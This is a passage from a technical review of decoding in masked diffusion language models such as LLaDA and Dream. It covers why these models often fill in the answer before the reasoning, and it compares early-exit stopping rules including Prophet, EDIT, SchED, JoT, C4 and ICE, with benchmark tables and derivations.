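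When the decoder can fill any position, it often fills in the text backwards from the end. Horvitz and colleagues show this with a GSM8K problem about buying 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The correct total is $64. They ran LLaDA on an open canvas of 128 positions, filling the position where the model's prediction had the lowest entropy.

By step 10, the end of the canvas already contained "Solution: 48". By step 20, the sum "$30 + $18 = 48" had appeared just before it, and the rest of the working came later. The finished text has eight glasses at full price but gives their cost as 6 × $5 = $30. It also gives the discounted price as $3.60 instead of $3, and multiplies it by five although there are eight discounted glasses. Despite these errors, the steps add up to 48.

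Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Early Decisions Matter*, traced this backward growth to what they call proximity bias, where the model quickly becomes confident about the positions next to a visible token. They tested LLaDA-8B on GSM8K with an open canvas of 256 positions, filling two per step. The decoder usually filled the last position first, with an end-of-text marker, and then worked back towards the prompt. End markers took up 144.6 positions on average, and most of the actual content appeared only in the final stages.

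An answer can settle early because of its position, regardless of how easy it is. It usually sits right next to the end markers, so it is among the first content filled in as decoding spreads backward from them.

Huang, Liu and colleagues found that a filled position can have this effect by itself. In *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models* (2025), they placed a single space three quarters of the way along the canvas, and the decoder filled outwards from it. Without the space, the decoder tends to fill both ends first and move towards the middle. They attribute that pattern partly to the same local bias and partly to fixed templates in the training data, which make the tokens at the edges easy to predict. Fixed text near the end of the canvas can cause a similar problem. *When Confidence Misleads* (2026) proposes lowering the confidence scores of nearby positions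 early in the run, so the decoder doesn't fill them too soon.

In Yu and colleagues' reversed layout, the answer was at the top, close to the prompt, but at D4 it still did not settle for about 200 steps. Low confidence in the answer can evidently outweigh the influence of nearby visible text.

The position the decoder fills first also affects the final answer. Kim and colleagues generated 256 runs per GSM8K question, varying only this position, and sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. They then kept the first four of 32 steps from some of these runs and sampled the remaining tokens at random. The new continuations were correct 69.1% of the time when the original run had been correct, and 36.1% when it had been incorrect. Part of this gap probably comes from question difficulty, because easy questions supply more of the correct runs.

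### Decoder settings can reverse the order

If end markers trigger the backward growth, suppressing them should delay the answer. Yeom and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with LLaDA-8B. With suppression, 17% of responses were answer-first. Without it, 90.8% of responses contained an answer with almost nothing before it, and 77% of the 22 that did contain reasoning were answer-first. The difference is in the expected direction, but 22 responses is a small sample, and they may be unusual because most responses without suppression contained almost no reasoning.

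Block decoding has the largest effect of all. On MATH-500, Yeom and colleagues found that blocks of 32 brought LLaDA-8B's answer-first rate down from 73.9% to zero. Horvitz and colleagues saw the same shift in the average step at which the answer appeared on 500 GSM8K questions, using a canvas of 128:

| Order | LLaDA, answer step | Dream, answer step | LLaDA, tokens written | Dream, tokens written |
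|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 84.3 | 78.1 | 115.3 | 105.1 |
| Blocks of 32 | 82.8 | 76.3 | 112.3 | 103.1 |
| Free order | 16.9 | 18.7 | 75.0 | 24.3 |

The last two columns, which leave out end markers, matter for interpreting the free-order results because Dream's answer came early mainly in responses with hardly any text. LLaDA's free-order responses averaged 75 tokens, so most of the text was usually still unwritten when an answer came at step 17.

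With blocks of 32 tokens, the answer appeared almost as late as under strict left-to-right filling. The decoder could choose among many positions within each block, but it stayed close to left-to-right order. LLaDA put 47.1% of tokens in the leftmost blank position, and on average the position it chose was about three places from the leftmost blank.

### High confidence in the wrong digit

Filling in the easy parts first makes sense if a model is confident only when it has the information it needs to predict a token. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) tested this with long addition, where the correct order of work is known. In 2447 + 3555 = 6002, the units add up to 12, which produces a carry. The next two columns each add up to 9, so they pass the carry along, and the first digit becomes 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. A model that uses only nearby columns misses the carry and predicts 5. Since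 long chains of nines are rare, this shortcut works on most sums, and the model can learn to be confident in it.

Kim and No gave the base version of LLaDA-8B 200 additions of 32-digit numbers in which the carry had to pass through 28 columns. The model solved all 200 when the decoder filled in the digits from right to left, following the carry, but 183 when it filled them in by confidence. Of the 17 failures, 15 had a wrong digit at the top of the chain, where the carry arrives. The model gave these wrong digits an average probability of 0.96, and the decoder made them final while about half of the chain was still blank.

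The model and the problems were identical in the two conditions, so the decoding order caused the errors. Decoding by confidence was still far better than decoding in a random order, which solved only 48.5% of the same problems.

Training can strengthen the shortcut. Kim and No trained small models from scratch on 32-digit addition, some with ordinary random masking and some with PUMA, a method that uses the model's own confidence to choose which positions are visible during training. On the longest chains, the error rate under confidence-based decoding was 0.8% with random masking and 9.2% with PUMA. The PUMA model filled the digit at the top of the chain before any digit within it in 32.9% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the random-masking model. All 751 of these early digits followed the shortcut, which gave the right carry in 441 cases and the wrong one in 310.

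Confidence is a reasonable guide on some tasks. On Sudoku, it beat two orders that Kim and No took from a conventional solver, and PUMA raised accuracy on blank cells from 62.9% to 75.3%. Filling the cell with the most confident prediction first suits Sudoku because each correct digit narrows the choices for other cells. On nested arithmetic expressions, working from the inside out gave no consistent gain over confidence.

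The addition experiments show that a decoder can fix a token before finishing the work it depends on, because the model is confident in a guess. They contain no written rationale, so they do not show directly why a decoder commits to an answer before its reasoning. The 48 in the glasses problem looks like a similar guess, although nobody has checked whether a comparable shortcut produced it.

### Why Dream's order differs from LLaDA's

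Dream may tend to write in the order of the page, which would explain two results that otherwise look inconsistent. When the reasoning was printed first, Dream had almost no backfill on MATH-500, so its answers nearly always settled after the reasoning. When the answer was printed first, it lost 46 points on GSM8K, which suggests that it settled on answers before working through the problems.

Two other measurements support this. In Horvitz and colleagues' free-order runs, Dream put 73.1% of its tokens into the leftmost blank position, compared with 40.8% for LLaDA. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) tested how well the models use information at different distances from a blank. Both did best when the relevant text was close by, but Dream generally did better when that text was to the left of the blank, the only side an autoregressive model can use.

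Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to Dream's autoregressive origin, but nobody has isolated that cause. A clean test would be to train the same network on the same data with and without the autoregressive start. The closest to a controlled comparison is LLaDA-8B against LLaDA-1.5, which have nearly the same pattern of backfill. This suggests that LLaDA-1.5's extra preference training has little effect on whether the answer or the reasoning settles first, but the comparison doesn't test the effect of pretraining.

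The answer-first and backfill rates come only from these three small models. In larger models that generate block by block, the order also depends on block length, regardless of training history. With 32-token blocks, most of a worked solution usually falls in blocks before the one containing the answer. A 256-token block, as in DiffusionGemma, could hold both a short solution and its answer, so the answer could settle first.

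## How does a decoder decide that it can stop early?

An early-exit decoder has to estimate whether the answer has settled without knowing the correct answer. Prophet, which Li and colleagues based on their timing study, does this using the model's confidence at the answer positions. In their tests, it reduced the number of steps by a factor of 1.2 to 3.4 with little change in most scores. Three other groups tested Prophet on GSM8K and found much larger accuracy losses.

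### Prophet's rule

At each masked position, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Prophet monitors a set of answer positions, $A$. After $k$ steps, it takes the gap between the two highest logits at each of these positions and averages the gaps:

$$g_{k,i} = L^{(1)}_{k,i} - L^{(2)}_{k,i}, \qquad \bar g_k = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} g_{k,i}.$$

A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, so the gap gives the ratio between the two highest probabilities:

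$$\frac{p^{(1)}}{p^{(2)}} = e^{\,g}.$$

A gap of 0 is a tie, and a gap of 5 means the top prediction is about 148 times as probable as the runner-up.

Prophet compares the average gap with a threshold that falls during the run. If $u$ is the fraction of the planned steps completed, the thresholds for GSM8K are

$$\tau(u) = \begin{cases} 8.0 & u < 0.33 \\ 5.0 & 0.33 \le u < 0.67 \\ 3.5 & u \ge 0.67. \end{cases}$$

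These correspond to ratios of about 2,981, 148 and 33 to 1. If the average gap reaches the threshold, Prophet fills every remaining mask with its top prediction and stops. Otherwise, the decoder takes an ordinary step and checks again.

Suppose a GSM8K run has 256 planned steps. After 64 steps (25% of the run), the average gap is 6.2, which is below the threshold of 8.0, so decoding continues. The gap then drops to 4.5 while the model's predictions for the working change, and returns to 6.2 after 102 steps (40% of the run). The threshold is now 5.0, so Prophet stops and fills in the remaining roughly 150 positions at once. If the gap had stayed at 6.2, Prophet would have stopped at step 85, when the threshold fell, even though the model had become no more confident.

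Li and colleagues argue for lowering the threshold because early predictions are noisy, which makes stopping on them riskier, and because less computation is left to save late in the run. But the second reason seems to favor a stricter threshold, since there is less reason to risk an error when stopping saves little.

The average can also be high when one token is uncertain. If an answer has two tokens with gaps of 12.0 and 0.4, the average is 6.2, but the second token's top prediction is only 1.5 times as probable as its runner-up. Prophet stops the first time the average exceeds the threshold, without checking whether the answer has stayed the same over several steps.

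### Accuracy and savings

Li and colleagues tested LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B on twelve benchmarks. In 19 of the 24 comparisons, Prophet's score was within 1.5 points of the full run's. The table includes typical results and the largest changes:

| Test | Model | Full run | Prophet | Steps divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | LLaDA | 77.1% | 77.9% | 1.63 |
| MMLU | LLaDA | 54.1% | 54.0% | 2.34 |
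| HumanEval (programming) | LLaDA | 30.5% | 30.5% | 1.20 |
| Sudoku | Dream | 89.0% | 89.0% | 3.40 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | LLaDA | 34.4% | 46.1% | 2.31 |
| TruthfulQA | Dream | 55.6% | 53.2% | 1.83 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | LLaDA | 73.8% | 70.5% | 1.71 |

Stopping early probably didn't make LLaDA more truthful, despite the 11.7-point gain on TruthfulQA, since Dream's score fell on the same test. Li and colleagues score the answer they extract from the generated text, and they note that the model sometimes fails to give one in the required format. Fewer such failures could account for some of the gain, but Li and colleagues don't report how many there were.

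On GSM8K, Prophet stopped after an average of about 160 steps, 38% fewer than the full 256. That is a much smaller reduction than one might expect from the timing study's 97% figure, partly because that figure came from random remasking with a single block, while Prophet's main GSM8K runs used blocks of 32. Prophet also stops only once the model is confident, which can happen well after the correct answer first appears.

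These savings are measured in steps, which don't translate directly into time. *Commit Locally, Exit Globally* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both for Prophet on GSM8K. With LLaDA, Prophet used 185 of 256 steps, a reduction by a factor of 1.38, but produced tokens only 1.19 times as fast. With Dream, it reduced steps by a factor of 3.36 and was 3.16 times as fast.

### Is it better than simply using fewer steps?

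A simpler way to save computation is to plan fewer steps from the start and keep more tokens at each one. Li and colleagues compared this with Prophet for LLaDA on GSM8K:

| Canvas | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | 128 steps | 256 steps | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 positions | 7.7% | 22.5% | 58.8% | 76.2% | 77.1% | 77.9% (about 160 steps) |
| 128 positions | 21.8% | 50.3% | 67.9% | 71.3% | – | 72.7% (about 74 steps) |

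On the longer canvas, a fixed budget of 128 steps came within 1.7 points of Prophet while using fewer steps. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so each score has a standard error of just over a point, and the difference could be chance. The case for Prophet is stronger on the shorter canvas, where it scored 4.8 points more than the 64-step run using about ten more steps. A fixed budget equal to Prophet's average number of steps would have been a fairer comparison.

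Li and colleagues also varied the block length on the shorter canvas:

| Block length | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 67.1% | 68.7% | 71.3% | 59.9% | 33.1% |
| Prophet | 72.8% | 73.3% | 72.7% | 69.8% | 52.2% |

Prophet helped most with the largest blocks, but its score there, 52.2%, is still about 20 points below its score with blocks of 32. Li and colleagues say large blocks do badly because the decoder fills in too many tokens in parallel. But if these runs used the usual budget of one step per position, the decoder kept one token per step at every block length. It's therefore unclear why full runs did so badly with large blocks or why stopping early recovered some of the loss.

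The shape of the threshold schedule seems to matter little. On GSM8K, a threshold that fell linearly from 8.0 to 3.5 scored 77.4% in 154 steps, compared with 77.9% in 160 steps for the three-stage schedule. But Li and colleagues changed the thresholds between tasks. The final threshold was 2.5 for multiple-choice questions, 3.5 for GSM8K and 4.5 for programming, or ratios of about 12, 33 and 90 to 1. They describe the tuning as a light sweep on a small GSM8K validation set.

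Prophet must also be given the location of the answer. For multiple-choice questions, it monitors the single token after the suffix, and for GSM8K, the tokens after a separator between the working and the result. For programming, it monitors the whole function body, which leaves much less text outside the answer region that could still be unfinished when the answer settles. This may be why it saves so few steps on HumanEval.

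### Tests by other groups

Lee and colleagues tested Prophet as a baseline for their own stopping rule. So did Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Decoding Diffusion Language Models via Progress-Aware Confidence Schedules*, and Kohut, Shykula and colleagues (2026), in *Just on Time*. Their results on GSM8K, all with instruction-tuned models, were much worse than Li and colleagues' own:

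| Tested by | Model | Full run | Prophet | Steps divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | LLaDA | 77.1% | 77.9% | 1.63 |
| Li and colleagues | Dream | 75.3% | 75.2% | 1.71 |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Dream | 79.9% | 26.7% | 7.81 |
| Kohut and colleagues | LLaDA | 74.5% | 64.4% | 2.74 |
| Kohut and colleagues | Dream | 81.1% | 68.6% | 2.79 |
| Lee and colleagues | LLaDA | 66.0% | 38.0% | 1.38 |
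| Lee and colleagues | Dream | 85.0% | 16.0% | 3.36 |

In most of these tests, Prophet stopped much earlier than in Li and colleagues' runs. Kohut and colleagues used Li and colleagues' multiple-choice thresholds of 7.5, 5.0 and 2.5 instead of the stricter GSM8K settings, so in the last third of a run Prophet could stop at a ratio of 12 to 1 rather than 33 to 1.

Lee and colleagues' LLaDA runs lost 28 points even though they averaged 185 steps, more than Li and colleagues' 160, so stopping too early on average can't explain the loss. Some runs may still have stopped very early, and Prophet may also have monitored different positions. Lee and colleagues used only 100 questions, but sampling error alone can't explain a 28-point loss.

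Mohamed and colleagues attribute Prophet's failures on long outputs to the small region it monitors. Confidence can jump in that region while the rest of the text is unresolved, and a single jump is enough to make Prophet stop decoding. On MultiNews, a news summarisation test, Prophet cut Dream's steps by a factor of 31, but the score for word overlap with a reference summary fell from 24.4 to 2.8. With the base version of Dream, Prophet barely affected accuracy, but it cut steps by a factor of only 1.07 on average across ten tests.

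These three groups each proposed a competing method, so they had little incentive to tune Prophet carefully. Their results still suggest that its accuracy depends heavily on the thresholds and the choice of answer positions.

### What happens to the rationale

When Prophet stops, it fills in all the missing text from a single pass of the network, so neighbouring words or numbers may not fit together. In the GSM8K runs, about 96 of the 256 positions were still unfilled at the average exit, though some of these would have become padding.

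Any answer tokens still masked at the exit are filled in the same pass as the remaining rationale tokens, so those rationale tokens can't have served as input to the answer. In Li and colleagues' example about bolts of fiber, the key calculation was still masked at the exit. If Prophet fills it in correctly, it does so after the answer is fixed.

Li and colleagues say the rationale may keep some noise, but that they saw no significant loss of fluency or grammar. GSM8K can't test this because it scores only the final answer. Programs are a stricter test, since one wrong token anywhere can make them fail. When Lee and colleagues ran Prophet with LLaDA on HumanEval, it stopped after 124 of 384 steps on average, and the share of working programs fell from 40.2% to 3.0%. Li and colleagues found no loss on the same benchmark, but their runs stopped much later.

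### A signal saved from training

*EDIT* (Hsieh, Wang and Kung, 2025) uses a record of the model's fine-tuning, instead of its confidence in the answer, to decide when to stop. The method assumes that some parts of the network matter more for reasoning, and that training reveals which ones.

Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on reasoning problems by training small matrices added to the network. For each trained parameter, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) keeps a running average $M$ of the gradient, which is the slope of the loss, and a running average $V$ of its square. From these it computes an update,

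$$U = \frac{M}{\sqrt{V} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update is large when the gradient keeps pointing the same way. EDIT averages these updates over the whole of fine-tuning and condenses them into a list of 4,096 numbers, one for each output of the chosen part of the network. Developers normally discard this information after training, and storing it takes only about 16 kilobytes.

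During generation, EDIT takes the network's internal activity at each visible token and measures how closely its direction matches the stored list. It turns these similarities into weights $P_k(s)$ that sum to 1 over the visible tokens $s$. It then measures how much the weights changed since the previous step:

$$D_k = \sum_s P_k(s) \log \frac{P_k(s)}{P_{k-1}(s)}.$$

The sum covers tokens visible at both steps, with the weights rescaled to sum to 1. EDIT stops work on the current block when $D_k$ stays below a limit for several steps in a row, typically 0.05 for six steps.

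EDIT cut the number of steps by 11.8% to 68.3% across five tests and three canvas lengths. On Countdown with 256 positions, it used 68.3% fewer steps and accuracy rose from 20.7% to 31.6%. On GSM8K with 512 positions, it saved only 11.8% of the steps, yet accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.2%. Hsieh and colleagues explain that in long solutions, the signal often settles before the reasoning is complete.

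They also derive conditions under which stopping early should leave the result unchanged, and report that 72.3% of the early stops met those conditions. But the weights are spread over positions in the text, so the proof shows only that the same visible token would remain the closest match to the stored list, not that the answer would stay the same.

EDIT doesn't need a reserved answer slot, but its limits still vary by task and canvas length. It also requires records from fine-tuning, which developers rarely release. Hsieh and colleagues compared EDIT's accuracy with that of full runs but not with Prophet's, so their results don't show which signal works better.

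### Rules that need no reserved slot

SchED, the method that Mohamed and colleagues propose, keeps Prophet's logit gap but averages it over the whole response. Its threshold falls smoothly, for example as

$$\tau(u) = 2.5 + 5\,e^{-4u},$$

which starts at 7.5 and approaches 2.5. With this schedule, the instruction-tuned Dream averaged 58.2 across ten tests, the same as with full runs, and the average speedup was 3.97. One multiple-choice science test, where the speedup was 16.38, accounts for much of that average. On GSM8K, accuracy went from 79.9% to 80.1% with a speedup of 2.12.

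SchED did worse with LLaDA. Mohamed and colleagues tested a base and an instruction-tuned version, and every schedule they tried lowered GSM8K accuracy in both. The smallest drops were from 47.8% to 43.8% in one version and from 51.9% to 37.4% in the other. Averaging over the whole response therefore doesn't reliably prevent a decoder from stopping too soon.

Kohut and colleagues' method, JoT, makes each token permanent once the model's confidence in it is high enough, rather than exiting at a single moment. Generation ends when no masks remain. For Dream, the top prediction normally has to be 90 times as probable as the runner-up, but the required ratio is lower near filled positions. It is about 45 if the two immediate neighbours are the only filled positions within eight positions of the token.

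Kohut and colleagues also estimate the risk of fixing a token too soon. Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate and the right token is one of the top two. If the top token is 90 times as likely as the runner-up, the runner-up has 1/91 of their combined probability. As more text appears, that share can rise or fall, but its expected value stays at 1/91. To overtake the top token, the runner-up must reach a share of at least 1/2. If this happened with probability $q$, the expected share would be at least $q/2$, so $q$ can be at most 2/91, or about 2.2%. Over 256 positions, the expected number of reversals is therefore at most about 5.6.

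The weakness of confidence-based stopping is that it relies on accurate probabilities. In Kim and No's addition experiments, LLaDA assigned very high probability to wrong digits. Kohut and colleagues found similar errors in JoT's output, such as a high-confidence "× 2" where the solution needed "/ 2", though full runs had the same kinds of error.

On GSM8K, JoT lowered Dream's accuracy from 81.1% to 78.8% while using 5.54 times fewer steps, and LLaDA's from 74.5% to 73.4% while using 3.75 times fewer steps. Kohut and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same test sets they report, so the results may be somewhat worse on new questions.

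Lee and colleagues instead check whether the answer has stopped changing. At each step, their method, C4, extracts the current answer from wherever it appears in the text. It stops when the average probability of the answer's tokens is at least 0.7 and the answer has appeared at least $\max(3, 2m)$ times in a row, where $m$ is the number of times the answer has changed so far. In a run that gives 12, 18, 18, 20, 20, 20, 20, the answer has changed twice, so C4 can stop at the fourth 20. An answer that changes often has to hold for longer, which addresses Prophet's tendency to stop on a brief jump in confidence.

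C4 still requires an answer that a program can extract, and it searches only the current block and earlier ones. Some of the answer's tokens may also be permanent already, and the fact that those tokens stay the same is not evidence that the model would still predict them.

Lee and colleagues set the stopping rule's limits once, using 120 examples with LLaDA, and kept them unchanged for twelve tasks and for Dream. On GSM8K, LLaDA scored 64% using 62.5 of 256 steps, compared with 66% for the full run. Dream scored 85% both with 54.5 steps and with the full run. Much of this saving comes from a second part of C4, which keeps more tokens per step while generation continues. Early exit accounts for most of the saving on short-answer tasks such as MMLU, where LLaDA used 4.8 of 64 steps and its accuracy stayed at 64%.

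The difference between tasks is consistent with when answers settled in full LLaDA runs with block decoding. On short-answer tasks, 90% of runs had reached their final answer within the first 4% of decoding. On long reasoning tasks, reaching that 90% took up to 96% of decoding, so an early exit could save almost nothing.

*Progressive Refinement Regulation for Accelerating Diffusion Language Model Decoding* (2026) also varies how long it refines each token, based on how that token's prediction is likely to develop, so easy tokens can finish while harder ones continue to change.

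## What changes when a place for the answer is reserved in advance?

An early-exit decoder must locate the answer's positions before it can check whether the answer has settled. An answer slot reserves those positions in advance with fixed text inside the canvas, as the suffix "Answer:" did in Li and colleagues' timing study. The decoder can then read the model's probabilities for the answer at every step, even while most of the reasoning is still blank. Two methods that use such a slot, ICE and reasoning-as-infilling, cut LLaDA's decoding on GSM8K by between a quarter and three quarters with little loss of accuracy. ICE's largest reported speed-up, 276.67 times on MMLU, came from runs with almost no written reasoning.

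### Fixed text inside the canvas

A masked diffusion model can take fixed text anywhere in its output, because it learned in training to fill gaps that have text on both sides. In reasoning-as-infilling, the method that Horvitz and colleagues propose, the canvas starts as

$$\underbrace{\square\,\square\,\cdots\,\square}_{\text{reasoning}}\ \ \text{The answer is}\ \ \underbrace{\square\,\cdots\,\square}_{\text{answer}}$$

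where each square is a masked position. In the example of Ana's pens, the user would write "answer:" into positions 8 and 9 before the first step, which leaves position 10 as the slot.

The network predicts every masked position on every pass, so reading the answer slot takes no extra computation. An autoregressive model needs an extra pass for each reading, with the fixed text appended to the reasoning generated so far.

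A reserved slot also lets the decoder read an answer long before it could commit one. Kim and Choi's short-block records and Lee and colleagues' C4 cover only blocks the decoder has reached. Horvitz and colleagues also decode in blocks of 32 positions, but check the slot at the end of the canvas while the decoder is still working on earlier blocks.

### ICE's average-confidence test

*Thinking Inside the Mask* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ICE, short for In-Place Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Early Exit. ICE divides the canvas into a thinking section and an answer section, separated by fixed text. The thinking section contains a template of numbered steps with masks for the model to fill in.

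Decoding has two phases. In the first, the decoder fills in only thinking tokens and keeps the whole answer masked. At each step $k$, it computes the average confidence over the set of answer positions $A$:

$$\bar c_k = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \max_v\, p_{k,i}(v),$$

where $p_{k,i}(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$. The second phase begins when this average reaches a threshold or the steps run out. The decoder then fills in the entire answer in one pass.

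Jin and colleagues based this rule on confidence curves for GSM8K and MATH, the set of competition problems that MATH-500 is drawn from. Average confidence in the answer section rose quickly and then stayed high while the thinking section was still changing. They conclude that the model often reaches the correct answer well before it finishes the reasoning. But the curves measure only confidence, and they would look the same if the model quickly became confident in wrong answers.

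As with Prophet, averaging can hide uncertain tokens. Suppose a slot has ten positions, three for the digits of the answer and seven for padding. If the model gives each digit a probability of 0.5 and each padding token a probability of 1, the average confidence is 0.85.

Jin and colleagues also found that when confidence changed sharply on GSM8K, the tokens the decoder had just filled in were mostly numbers. We would expect this if the answer depends on the visible working. However, GSM8K solutions are full of numbers, so the finding needs a comparison with the tokens filled in at other steps.

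### Adding up entropies instead

Horvitz and colleagues measure uncertainty with entropy. For an answer token $a_j$ with probabilities $p(v)$, the entropy is

$$H(a_j) = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v),$$

measured in nats. It is 0 when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The relevant quantity is the joint entropy $H(a)$ of the whole answer $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, but a single pass gives only separate probabilities for each position. The decoder therefore adds up the separate entropies and stops when the total falls below a threshold $\gamma$:

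$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{n} H(a_j) < \gamma.$$

The total can never be smaller than the joint entropy. To see why, let $p(a)$ be the joint probability of an answer and $q(a) = \prod_j p(a_j)$ the product of its separate token probabilities, all given the prompt and the visible text. Averaging $-\ln q(a)$ over $p$ gives $S$, so

$$S - H(a) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Because $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$,

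$$-\sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)} = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{q(a)}{p(a)} \le \sum_a \big(q(a) - p(a)\big) \le 0,$$

where the sums run over answers with $p(a) > 0$. Hence $S \ge H(a)$, with equality when the answer tokens are independent of one another.

Take a two-token answer and a threshold of 0.1. If the top prediction at each position has a probability of 0.98 and a single alternative has the rest, each token has an entropy of

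$$-(0.98 \ln 0.98 + 0.02 \ln 0.02) \approx 0.098.$$

The total is about 0.20, so the decoder continues. With top probabilities of 0.995, the total is about 0.06 and the decoder stops. If the remaining 0.005 at each position were spread evenly over 100 tokens, the total would be about 0.11 and the decoder would continue. ICE's confidence test uses only the top probability, so this difference doesn't affect it.

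Because the bound can exceed the joint entropy, the decoder may run longer than necessary, but it never stops while the joint entropy is above the threshold. Suppose the answer is 25 with probability 0.98 and 36 with probability 0.02, with one token per digit. The first digit determines the second, so the joint entropy is 0.098, which is below the threshold. The separate entropies add up to 0.20, which is above it, so the decoder continues.

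Adding the entropies also prevents a low-entropy token from hiding a high-entropy one. In the earlier example of an answer with logit gaps of 12.0 and 0.4, the second token alone has an entropy of at least 0.67 nats, far above 0.1.

The two methods also fill in the answer differently. ICE takes the top prediction at every answer position at once, which can combine parts of different answers. If the answer 25 has a probability of 0.4 and 36 and 46 have 0.3 each, the most probable first digit is 2 and the most probable second digit is 6. ICE would then output 26, which has zero probability under the model. Horvitz and colleagues sample the answer from the model's joint distribution, so later tokens depend on earlier ones.

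Neither test measures whether the answer is right. On GSM8K, Horvitz and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the slot's entropy and whether the final answer was correct. The probability of the known correct answer, measured in the slot, predicted final correctness better than a 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade reasoning steps. That comparison favours the slot, since its score uses the correct answer, which isn't available during ordinary decoding.

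### Where ICE's accuracy gains come from

Jin and colleagues report one version of ICE tuned for speed and one tuned for accuracy. Speed-ups are in brackets:

| Test | Model | Full run | ICE, tuned for speed | ICE, tuned for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | LLaDA-8B | 46.6% | 46.0% (4.12×) | 63.8% (1.67×) |
| GSM8K | LLaDA-1.5 | 45.2% | 45.6% (3.21×) | 58.2% (1.52×) |
| MATH | LLaDA-8B | 23.9% | 23.7% (1.67×) | 26.9% (1.13×) |
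| MATH | LLaDA-1.5 | 22.7% | 22.7% (1.70×) | 25.3% (1.14×) |

ICE's gain of 17.3 points on GSM8K starts from a weak baseline. Jin and colleagues decoded all 256 positions as a single block, a setting in which LLaDA often writes end markers or the answer too early. With the same number of positions but blocks of 32, LLaDA-8B scored 77.1% in Li and colleagues' full runs. Horvitz and colleagues found a similar gap with 128 positions, where LLaDA scored 78.0% with blocks of 32 and 53.4% in free order. ICE seems to recover a little over half of the accuracy lost by using a single block, although the studies may also differ in prompts and scoring.

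The fixed text produced the accuracy gain for LLaDA-8B. Dividing the canvas into thinking and answer sections raised GSM8K accuracy from 46.6% to 56.0%, and adding the step template raised it to 64.4%. Turning on early exit then lowered it slightly to 63.8%. The best number of steps in the template was three for GSM8K and four for MATH, and accuracy fell with more than six steps.

A chain-of-thought prompt *before* the canvas lowered LLaDA-8B's score to 40.5%. This is consistent with Yeom and colleagues' finding that an instruction to think step by step makes LLaDA more often commit to its answer before the reasoning. Lee, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Diffusion Language Models through Template Infilling*, saw the same contrast without early exit. On a canvas of 128 positions with no blocks, spreading fixed phrases through the output raised the instruction-tuned LLaDA's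 GSM8K score from 49.6% to 71.5%, while placing guidance before the output gave 49.2%.

With block decoding, the problem the slot corrects is much smaller. In Horvitz and colleagues' runs with blocks of 32, adding the slot changed accuracy by −0.4 to +2.8 points across two models and two tests.

Some of the gain may also come from answers being easier to extract. Kim and Choi write accuracy as $A = CQ$, where $C$ is the share of responses from which a program can extract a valid answer and $Q$ is the accuracy among those responses. They tested Nemotron, a diffusion model for images and text, on science questions. When they asked for just an option letter instead of reasoning and an answer, $A$ rose from 57.0% to 76.5%. $C$ rose from 69.2% to 90.2%, while $Q$ rose only from 82.3% to 84.8%, so about 17.6 of the 19.5 points came from having more valid answers. A reserved slot could help in the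 same way, but testing this would require measuring $C$ with and without one.

### A speed-up of 276.67 times

On multiple-choice tests, ICE's speed-ups were much larger. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, ICE made LLaDA-8B 19.24 times as fast and LLaDA-1.5 42.08 times as fast, and accuracy rose by about five points in both. On MMLU, it made LLaDA-8B 133.08 times as fast, and accuracy rose from 49.7% to 62.8%. The largest speed-up, 276.67 times, was for LLaDA-1.5, whose accuracy rose from 60.4% to 61.1%.

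The baseline for that record used a canvas of 512 positions and 512 steps to answer each multiple-choice question. If every pass takes the same time, ICE needed an average of

$$\frac{512}{276.67} \approx 1.9$$

passes per question. At one thinking token per pass, the model had written at most a word or two of reasoning when it answered. The same calculation gives about 1.9 passes for LLaDA-8B on MMLU, 12 to 13 for both models on GPQA, and 62 for LLaDA-8B on GSM8K with the faster version of ICE.

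The size of the speed-up therefore depends mostly on how many steps the baseline uses. LLaDA-8B's baseline had 256 steps, half as many as LLaDA-1.5's, and its speed-up was about half as large even though ICE used about the same number of passes for both models. It would be more useful to compare ICE with the same model asked to answer with only a letter, which takes a similar number of passes.

For LLaDA-1.5, hundreds of extra steps didn't improve accuracy on MMLU. A single-block baseline may fill much of its canvas with end markers and contain little reasoning, so this result doesn't show that reasoning is useless on these questions.

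### Smaller savings with a stricter rule

Horvitz and colleagues reserved ten answer positions on a canvas of 256 and compared three conditions, all with blocks of 32 and one token per step:

| Test | Model | No slot | Slot, full run | Slot, early exit | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | LLaDA | 76.6% | 79.4% | 78.6% | 1.3× |
| GSM8K | Dream | 80.1% | 79.8% | 76.7% | 1.1× |
| MATH-500 | LLaDA | 33.8% | 33.4% | 31.9% | 1.2× |
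| MATH-500 | Dream | 33.4% | 35.6% | 33.2% | 1.0× |

The threshold for LLaDA on GSM8K was 0.1. Dream needed a much looser threshold of 0.7, and even then it saved little time and lost about three points. Horvitz and colleagues suggest that Dream's autoregressive origin may be the reason. But Dream doesn't always settle a reserved answer late. Yeom and colleagues found that it committed a reserved option letter after only 0.7% of the run, compared with 2% for LLaDA-8B. However, choosing one of four letters is a different task from producing a number, and a token can be the most confident on the canvas while its entropy is still well above a fixed threshold.

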